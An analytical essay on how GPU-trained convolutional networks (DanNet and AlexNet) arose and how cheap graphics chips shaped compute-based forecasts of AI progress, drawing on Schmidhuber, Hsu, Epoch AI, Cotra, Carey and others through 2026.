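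Schmidhuber reports that DanNet had an error rate of 0.56% on traffic signs, compared with 1.16% for human test subjects and 1.69% for the best rival program, from Yann LeCun's team. The winning entry averaged the outputs of several networks.

From this, Schmidhuber concludes that speeding up known training methods with GPUs was "the only really important CNN-related task" of the time. His argument is serious because the main methods already existed. Kunihiko Fukushima had published the basic CNN architecture in 1979, other researchers had trained CNNs with backpropagation by the late 1980s, and max-pooling, which shrinks an image by keeping only the largest value in each small region, dates from the early 1990s. IDSIA combined these methods, ran them much faster, and did better than specialized methods on digits, objects, signs and cells. The 2010 perceptron is the clearest example because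 its design was even older. On this view, AlexNet was a similar but later network.

### AlexNet

ImageNet was a much harder test than CIFAR-10. The contest's training set has 1.2 million images in 1,000 classes, which is 24 times as many images and 100 times as many classes. AlexNet's input images also had 49 times as many pixels as CIFAR-10's.

Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012), in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained a network with 60 million weights in five convolutional and three fully connected layers. The network was too large for the 3 gigabytes of memory on one GTX 580 GPU, so they put half of the filters on each of two cards and let the cards exchange data only at certain layers. Ninety passes through the images took five to six days. Krizhevsky trained the network on a home computer in a bedroom at his parents' house, according to Hsu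 (2025), in *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*, written for the Computer History Museum.

The contest counted an answer as wrong if the correct label was not among a program's five best guesses. Toronto's entry had an error rate of 15.3%, and the runner-up, which used hand-designed image features, had 26.2%. The winning entry averaged the predictions of seven networks, two of which had first trained on a larger set of 15 million images. A single network trained only on the contest images had an error rate of 18.2%, 8 points lower than the runner-up's.

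Krizhevsky and colleagues changed the older methods as well as running them faster. They rank the rectified linear unit (ReLU), f(x) = max(0, x), as the most important feature of their design. It replaces the sigmoid or the similar tanh function. The slope of those functions is close to zero for large inputs, so the weights hardly change, while the ReLU keeps a slope of 1 for every positive input. In a test on CIFAR-10, a small CNN with ReLUs reached 25% training error six times faster than the same network with tanh. Many of the careful comparisons found a smaller speedup from moving tuned code from a CPU to a GPU.

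They also used dropout, which switches off each unit in two of the large layers with a probability of one half each time the network processes a training image. This keeps units from depending on particular other units. Dropout roughly doubled the number of training steps, but without it the network overfitted badly, fitting the training images too closely to do well on new ones.

Schmidhuber replies that both ideas predate the sources the Toronto paper credits (he traces ReLUs to Fukushima in 1969 and dropout to Stephen Hanson in 1990) and that neither is necessary to win vision contests. DanNet's wins support the second claim for smaller contests, but the evidence for ImageNet is weaker because Krizhevsky and colleagues give no score for a network without ReLUs or without dropout. They do report gains from three other features. Using a larger network across two cards lowered the error by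 1.2 points, balancing the activity of neighboring filters lowered it by another 1.2, and overlapping the pooling regions lowered it by 0.3. If these gains are additive, a single network without any of the three would still have beaten the runner-up by about 5 points.

### What Toronto took from IDSIA

Schmidhuber writes in the 2013 timeline that groups at Toronto, Stanford and Google "adopted" IDSIA's GPU networks, but the evidence supports a weaker claim about Toronto.

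Krizhevsky and colleagues do cite IDSIA, as Schmidhuber acknowledges in SwissCognitive's *Interview with Jurgen Schmidhuber* (2021). They cite two of its papers, the January 2011 report and a follow-up from February 2012, on error rates on MNIST, altered training images, pooling, and a design with parallel columns that they call "somewhat similar" to their own two-card network. They do not credit IDSIA with an earlier fast GPU implementation or mention that its GPU-trained CNNs had already won contests.

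Hsu reports that Krizhevsky had also written his own CUDA program for CNNs, cuda-convnet, and used it to train on CIFAR-10 before Sutskever persuaded him to try ImageNet in 2011. He then extended the program to run on several GPUs. Hsu does not say when Krizhevsky began writing it, so it could be older or newer than IDSIA's report. Nothing in either team's papers suggests that Toronto used IDSIA's code.

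Some of Schmidhuber's complaints about citation concern much older work, and the Toronto team later added some of the missing citations. The 2012 paper did not cite Fukushima's CNN, but a 2017 reprint does, along with early work on backpropagation by Seppo Linnainmaa and Paul Werbos. The reprint still omits the 1969 ReLU paper and Hanson's precursor of dropout.

### Why the field moved in 2012

Hsu calls DanNet's wins a milestone but says the datasets were too small for the wins to change the field of computer vision. He writes that almost none of the field's leading papers used neural networks before AlexNet, and almost all did afterward.

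Hsu mistakenly puts all four of DanNet's wins in 2011. Schmidhuber's own dates put two of them in 2012, as does his 2013 timeline. The error makes Hsu's argument look stronger than it is, because it suggests that vision researchers ignored four wins for a year. IDSIA presented DanNet at the main computer vision conference only in July 2012, and DanNet won its fourth contest in September. Krizhevsky presented AlexNet to vision researchers in Florence in October, so they had little time to react to most of DanNet's results before seeing AlexNet's more dramatic one.

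Schmidhuber also dates the two networks inconsistently. He usually places AlexNet in December 2012, when the paper appeared at a conference, but dates DanNet's wins by the contests. If AlexNet is dated by the Florence meeting instead, it came about 17 months after DanNet's first win and one month after its last.

Still, Hsu is probably right about the datasets. In a prologue to the 2017 reprint, Krizhevsky and colleagues recall that most vision researchers thought a network could never learn to classify objects in natural images from examples alone. Success on traffic signs and handwriting could not refute that belief, because a skeptic could accept those results and still doubt that a network would recognize a leopard in a photograph. ImageNet tested whether networks could classify objects in such photographs. In the epilogue, they give much of the credit to the pioneers of CNNs and call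 the labeled dataset by Fei-Fei Li's team the "essential missing ingredient". They also say that deep networks had needed "hugely more computation", but they do not present their own GPU code as the decisive step.

In a 2015 review in *Nature*, LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Hinton wrote that mainstream researchers had "largely forsaken" CNNs until the 2012 ImageNet contest. In *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)*, Schmidhuber calls this statement misleading and points to the traffic sign contest. But one laboratory's success doesn't show that the mainstream had changed its mind, so the statement can be accurate about the field and still omit a result readers should know.

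Neither Hinton nor LeCun seems to have publicly answered the claim about GPUs. Both commented on drafts of Schmidhuber's 2013 timeline, though he doesn't say on which parts. Hinton also reviewed the text of Hsu's article, which is the closest thing to a reply from Toronto. LeCun's view is easier to guess. His team had lost to DanNet in the traffic sign contest, so he knew what a GPU-trained CNN could do, but at the Florence meeting he called AlexNet, rather than DanNet, a turning point.

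### Several different firsts

Neither team was the first to train a CNN on a GPU. Raschka's *What are the first successful convolutional neural networks trained on a GPU* lists three earlier efforts, by Chellapilla and colleagues in 2006, Uetz and Behnke in 2009, and Strigl and colleagues in 2010. Even earlier, Bohn's *Kohonen Feature Mapping through Graphics Hardware* (1998) used graphics hardware for a Kohonen map, a simple neural network that groups similar examples without needing labels.

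| First | Earliest known example | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Neural computation on graphics hardware | Bohn's Kohonen map | 1998 |
| Inference with a multilayer perceptron | Oh and Jung; Rolfes | 2004 |
| Training with backpropagation | Steinkraus and colleagues | 2005 |
| Training a CNN | Chellapilla and colleagues | 2006 |
| Benchmark record by a GPU-trained network | Uetz and Behnke, on NORB | 2009 |
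| MNIST record by a deep perceptron without pre-training | Cireşan and colleagues | 2010 |
| Image contest won by a GPU-trained CNN | DanNet, on Chinese handwriting | 2011 |
| ImageNet contest won by a GPU-trained CNN | AlexNet | 2012 |

The first few rows depend on what later researchers happened to cite, so older examples may well turn up. The 2009 row is easy to overlook, but the NORB record that IDSIA broke in 2011 belonged to Uetz and Behnke, whose network had also trained on a GPU. IDSIA was therefore not the first to set a benchmark record using a GPU. The qualifiers in the 2010 row matter too, because a CNN without pre-training had already reached 0.40% error on MNIST in 2003. The 2010 result was new in showing that a deep network without a CNN's shared filters could do the same.

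### Inventing, scaling and persuading

Schmidhuber's view of the GPU work's importance has varied. In 2021 he called speed the only important task. In *Who invented convolutional neural networks?*, an August 2025 post reproduced by OKX, he concedes that DanNet was "mostly about engineering & scaling up" older insights. He adds that making CNNs work depended largely on whether a laboratory could afford the latest computers.

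It is hard to hold both positions and still rank DanNet far above AlexNet. If invention matters most, Fukushima and the others who developed CNNs before 1995 deserve most of the credit, and both GPU teams deserve much less. DanNet has a strong claim if scaling counts, but AlexNet scaled the same methods to a far larger problem. The remark about rich laboratories doesn't fit this episode well either. IDSIA's 2011 computer had four gaming cards, two of them GTX 580s, and Krizhevsky used two GTX 580s.

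The argument resumed in June 2026 with *Munich 1991*, in which Ha and Schmidhuber (2026) trace the main components of today's language models to work that Schmidhuber's group published in Munich in 1991, when computing was "millions of times more expensive". Critics objected that their case rests on ideas rather than hardware. In a Hacker News discussion of the essay, one commenter argued that the AI boom owes more to NVIDIA and to video games, which paid for the chips, than to anyone's work on neural networks in the 1990s. The commenter credited AlexNet with showing that large networks were practical on affordable hardware. DanNet had shown much of that a year earlier, on smaller problems.

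In *Five Months in Munich*, akmaier gives a more useful response, taking up Schmidhuber's own rule that the inventor of a method should get credit for inventing it and the popularizer only for popularizing it. Under this rule, Chellapilla, Puri and Simard get credit for the first known GPU-trained CNN, IDSIA for making such networks deep, fast and flexible enough to win contests, and Toronto for the result that convinced other researchers. The rule also implies that Toronto should have told its readers about the contests.

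Dates, error rates and reference lists can show who did what first, and they show that Toronto knew of IDSIA's work. That evidence leaves open whether AlexNet would have turned out the same without DanNet, and whether persuading a field deserves more credit than being right a year earlier. Toronto would probably have tried ImageNet anyway, since Krizhevsky had written his code separately. Two teams were writing fast CNN code for the same gaming cards at about the same time, so the breakthrough probably depended more on the cards than on either team.

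## What cheap graphics chips did to forecasts of AI progress

Researchers could buy GPUs for a few hundred dollars because people who played video games had already paid for most of the engineering. In 2006, there were far too few neural network researchers to pay for developing a chip for their work.

Cheap graphics cards let small laboratories train large networks. If computing power drives AI progress, forecasters also have to decide whether the move to GPUs started a trend that will continue or produced a one-time gain.

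### A thousand machines or three

*Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning* (Le, Ranzato and colleagues, 2012) describes a network with a billion connections that Google trained on CPUs. The network learned to detect faces from 10 million unlabeled images from the internet. Training took three days on 1,000 machines with a total of 16,000 cores.

A year later, *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems* (Coates, Huval and colleagues, 2013) repeated some of this work with gaming cards, using a cluster of 16 servers with four GTX 680s each. Three servers could train a billion-weight network in a couple of days, and all 16 could train one with 11.2 billion weights in about three days. The paper gives no prices, but many university departments could afford three servers and very few could afford a thousand.

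The GPUs' arithmetic speed alone can't explain such a large saving. Each core of the CPU that Intel tested in 2010 could do about 25 billion operations per second. If Google's cores were similar, its cluster had a peak of about 400 trillion, while 12 GTX 680s running well-tuned code managed about 12 trillion. Google's cluster must have either used little of its capacity or made more passes through the images.

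Coordinating many chips was hard for the GPU team too. Copying 250 million weights between machines takes at least 8 seconds over ordinary Ethernet, while a GPU needs only milliseconds per image to compute the corrections. Coates and colleagues used InfiniBand, a much faster network, and gave each GPU its own region of the image, so the GPUs mostly exchanged values near the borders between regions.

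Their first GPU code was also disappointing, running at 300 billion operations per second on chips capable of over a trillion. Each unit in their network took input from only a small patch of the image, through its own weights, so the weight matrix was mostly zeros. They changed the network so that blocks of units shared a patch. This turned the work into many small dense matrix products, which ran at 700 to 885 billion operations per second.

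The larger network's best face-detecting unit was right 86.5% of the time, compared with 88.2% in a network of 1.8 billion weights. The larger network also did worse on cats and human bodies. Forecasters who use computation as a measure of progress assume that researchers will find a good use for it, but in this case researchers had not yet found one.

### The forecasters' formula

Forecasts based on computing power usually rely on some version of this formula:

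training computation = spending × FLOP per dollar × share of peak speed achieved.

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. Suppose a $500 card can do 1.5 trillion of them per second and lasts three years. It could do about 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP in its lifetime, or 2.8 × 10¹⁷ per dollar.

Programs never reach a chip's peak speed, so the formula needs a third factor, the fraction of the peak that they reach. In OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* (2018), better known as "AI and Compute", Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez estimated AlexNet's training computation in two ways. Counting the operations directly gave 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Multiplying the peak speed of two GTX 580s by five and a half days and an assumed 33% utilization gave 5.0 × 10¹⁷. On the $500 card, a run of that size would use up about $5 of the purchase price, not counting electricity or failed experiments.

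The share of peak speed that programs reach can't grow for long, because a program already at a third of the peak can at most triple its speed. FLOP per dollar can keep compounding, so small disagreements about its growth rate lead to large differences in long-range forecasts. Schmidhuber's rule of thumb is that computing gets ten times cheaper every five years, or 100 times cheaper in a decade. If FLOP per dollar doubles every 2.5 years instead, the gain over a decade is 16-fold.

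Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, tested such rules in *Trends in GPU price-performance* (2022), using 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. Speed per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, or about 17-fold in a decade, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 13- to 22-fold. The rate depended on which GPUs they counted:

| Rate | Years to double | Gain in 10 years | Gain in 20 years |
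|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidhuber's rule | 1.5 | 100 | 10,000 |
| GPUs used in machine learning | 2.07 | 28 | 810 |
| All GPUs | 2.46 | 17 | 280 |
| Best value in each month | 2.95 | 10 | 110 |

Schmidhuber's rule fits older hardware better. Epoch AI lists studies from 2001 and 2014, mostly of CPUs, that found tenfold gains every 5.2 to 5.3 years. AI Impacts, a forecasting research group, found in *Recent trend in the cost of computing* that gains had been tenfold about every four years for a quarter-century but had slowed by the 2010s.

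Epoch AI left out GPUs made before 2006, partly because they were not built for general computing. Its trend therefore begins after GPUs became programmable and excludes any gain from switching from CPUs to GPUs. If that switch made training 5 to 20 times faster at a similar price, it equaled about 6 to 11 years of ordinary improvement in price-performance.

### The case for extending the trend

Amodei and Hernandez found that the computation used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. It grew 300,000-fold from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go-playing program. Before 2012, the doubling time had been about two years.

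"AI and Compute" describes the growth in training compute largely in terms of how researchers used GPUs. Before 2012, few people in machine learning used them. From 2012 to 2014, most of the large results came from one to eight GPUs, and from 2014 to 2016 they came from 10 to 100. After that, larger batches, automated searches for network designs and specialized chips such as Google's TPUs let researchers use far more hardware at once.

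Cheaper computing explains only a small part of the 300,000-fold increase. Over those five years, FLOP per dollar would have grown fourfold if it doubled every 2.5 years, or tenfold under Schmidhuber's rule. Most of the remaining factor of 30,000 to 75,000 came from spending more to run more chips for longer, which Amodei and Hernandez also call the main cause. They thought spending could grow further because the largest runs used hardware worth only a few million dollars, while the world spent a trillion dollars a year on hardware.

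Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, collected data on 123 systems and found slower growth. Training computation doubled every 21 months before 2010 and every 5.7 months afterward. They treat the largest models since late 2015, starting with AlphaGo, as a separate group whose computation doubled about every 10 months, though they warn that this slowdown could be noise.

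"Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning" reports that the computation used to train AI systems began growing faster around 2010, with no sudden jump. This counts against a one-time gain from GPUs as the whole explanation, because such a gain would have raised computation once without changing its growth rate. But the paper's data include only 19 systems from the 58 years before 2010, and later systems vary so much that a tenfold jump could easily go unnoticed. The size of the later increase is stronger evidence against a one-time gain. Doubling every 5.7 months for 12 years multiplies computation by about 40 million, far more than any plausible GPU speedup.

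In the 2020 draft report *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Ajeya Cotra used the formula to forecast when AI might transform the economy. According to Epoch AI's visual guide to the report, Cotra treats computation as a key bottleneck. The report uses comparisons with the human brain and with evolution to estimate how much computation it might take to train AI capable of this, and then estimates when someone could afford it. Cotra assumed that FLOP per dollar would double about every 2.5 years around 2025. That was faster than the doubling every three to four years that Cotra had estimated for 2008 to 2018, but slower than the older trend.

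### The case that the gain came only once

In *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020) distinguish between the speedup from GPUs and the later growth in computation. They put the total speedup from GPUs at about 35-fold by 2012, though this figure, like the others, depends on the CPU code used for comparison. From 2012 to 2019, the computation used by leading systems grew about tenfold a year, so a 35-fold gain equals about a year and a half of growth at that rate. AlexNet took under a week to train on two GPUs, but by 2019 the image classifier NoisyStudent took six days on about 1,000 TPUs.

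Thompson and colleagues found that the computation needed on ImageNet grew with roughly the ninth power of performance, so halving the error rate took about 500 times as much computation. Because more chips cost more money, they concluded that making progress by adding chips would soon become unaffordable.

Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, estimated when the money would run out. If the largest experiments grow tenfold a year and computing gets ten times cheaper only every 4 to 12 years, their cost grows tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. Carey started from about $10 million for AlphaGo Zero. A technology company willing to spend $20 billion on one experiment would reach its limit in 3.5 to 4.5 years, and a US government willing to spend 1% of GDP would reach its own in five or six. (Carey's formula contains a small slip, and the correct dates are a few months earlier.)

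Carey also considered a new kind of hardware that would make computing 1,000 times cheaper, a far larger gain than GPUs had brought. It would postpone the limit by only three or four years. A single hardware gain delays the limit less when spending is growing faster.

In *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"*, Garfinkel (2018) argued that fast growth in computation could be bad news. If computation had grown faster than people thought, each unit of it had produced less progress than they thought, and the growth would be harder to sustain. In other fields, such as drug development, people usually take rising inputs as a sign of trouble, so Garfinkel wanted a clear reason for treating AI differently.

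In *AI and Compute* (2022), a report from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser extended the 3.4-month trend into the future. They projected that the cost of the largest training run would exceed US GDP in June 2026 if computing got no cheaper, and only 11 months later, in May 2027, if FLOP per dollar doubled every two years. They suspected that the trend had already begun to slow, and they expected future progress to depend far more on efficiency than on huge increases in computation.

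Sara Hooker raises a different objection in her 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery*. She argues that research ideas often win because they suit the available hardware and software, not because they are better than the alternatives. It was lucky for neural network research that games needed chips for the same arithmetic. Coates and colleagues reshaped their network to run well on GPUs, which is a small example of hardware influencing research. If the gain came from a lucky match, forecasters can't count on another one, and a better method that runs badly on GPUs may never get a fair trial. The argument is plausible but hard to test, since nobody knows how well the neglected methods would have done on chips that suited them.

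### How the forecasts turned out

The 3.4-month trend broke down almost at once. Sevilla and colleagues cite an analysis by Alex Lyzhov, who found that GPT-3, the largest training run of 2020, used only 1.5 times as much computation as AlphaGo Zero. If the trend had held, GPT-3 would have used more than 500 times as much, and a run in July 2025, when xAI released Grok 4, would have used about 3 × 10³¹ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, the largest run in its overview of AI trends, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly 50,000 times less.

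The slower trend held up much better. Epoch AI finds that training computation for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) puts growth for the most notable models at 4.1-fold a year since 2010. At these rates, computation doubles every five to six months, close to the 5.7 months that Sevilla and colleagues found. Extending their line for the largest models from early 2022 with a 5.7-month doubling time gives about a quarter of the computation used to train Grok 4. That is a small miss, since a record-breaking run should lie above an average trend. Using their 10-month doubling time for the largest models instead gives about 1/35 of Grok 4's computation.

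Carey, Lohn and Musser were therefore right that tenfold growth every year could not last. But growth slowed to fivefold years before anyone reached Carey's spending limits, and the shift away from computation that Lohn and Musser expected did not follow. Garfinkel's pessimistic reading implied that AI would look underwhelming once growth slowed, but chatbots and much better image generators came after the slowdown.

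Cotra's forecast erred in the other direction. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) draws on John Crox's 2025 reassessment of a related forecasting model by Tom Davidson. Crox updated the inputs with Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025 and with projections of what AI companies plan to do. He found that Cotra and Davidson had underestimated the yearly growth of effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more hardware.

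Hardware performance per dollar has also improved faster than Cotra assumed. According to Epoch AI's latest price-performance data, average performance per dollar grew about 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, doubling every 1.7 years. The 90% confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 2.3 years, which includes Schmidhuber's rule and excludes Cotra's 2.5. However, the series covers only three years, and almost all the improvement came after mid-2024, when buyers switched to NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. It also weights each chip by how much buyers spent on it and adjusts for the number of bits in each operation, while the 2022 study counted every GPU model equally and used 32-bit operations.

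The rate looks similar over a longer period. NVIDIA's GB300, which began selling in volume in 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 and is roughly 200 times as fast. Speed per dollar therefore rose 37-fold in nine years, doubling every 1.7 years.

Recent growth in AI computing has come more from higher spending than from better performance per dollar, much as it did from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero. Epoch AI's estimates for individual chips add up to about $3.8 billion of purchases in the first quarter of 2023 and $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025, a 16-fold increase. Performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold over the same period.

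### AI buyers now pay for the chips

Data centers accounted for 37% of NVIDIA's revenue in 2021, and Lohn and Musser wrote that most GPUs still went into uses such as personal computers, gaming and cryptocurrency mining. Technology companies are now the largest buyers of AI chips. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. NVIDIA's H100, which dominated AI chip purchases in 2023, cost about $30,000 that year. Coates and colleagues had hoped that cheap hardware would let many more researchers train huge networks, but the largest networks soon became too expensive for most laboratories.

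This change weakens the forecasters' assumption that they can estimate spending and FLOP per dollar separately, then multiply them. That assumption was sound when Krizhevsky bought two gaming cards, because his purchase had no effect on their price. AI companies now buy so many chips that their spending affects both the price and the next design. A shortage can push prices up, as in 2021, when some GPUs sold for two or three times retail. High spending also pays for faster development of AI chips, which may help explain the recent improvement. If AI spending fell, chip development could slow with it, whereas in 2012 gamers would have kept buying GPUs whatever happened to neural networks.

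Profit margins also matter more. By Epoch AI's figures, Google's TPU v6e delivers about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as NVIDIA's GB300. The comparison favors Google because it uses what Google pays its manufacturing partners, while the GB300's price includes NVIDIA's high margin. But it suggests that competition could make computing cheaper even without better chips, which a forecast based only on engineering trends would miss.

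Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from a peak of about sixfold in 2023. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before NVIDIA's Rubin chips arrive in quantity.

Leading laboratories have grown faster than the total supply of computing power by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. Anthropic's spending on computing has also grown about fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That quarterly figure covers much more than training, but it is already half of what Carey thought a company could spend on a single experiment. If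 growth continued at the same rate, Anthropic's yearly spending would rise from about $40 billion to over $2.5 trillion in three years. Carey set the limit too low, but the argument still applies, because once a few laboratories hold most of the world's AI chips, their computing power can grow only about as fast as the total supply.
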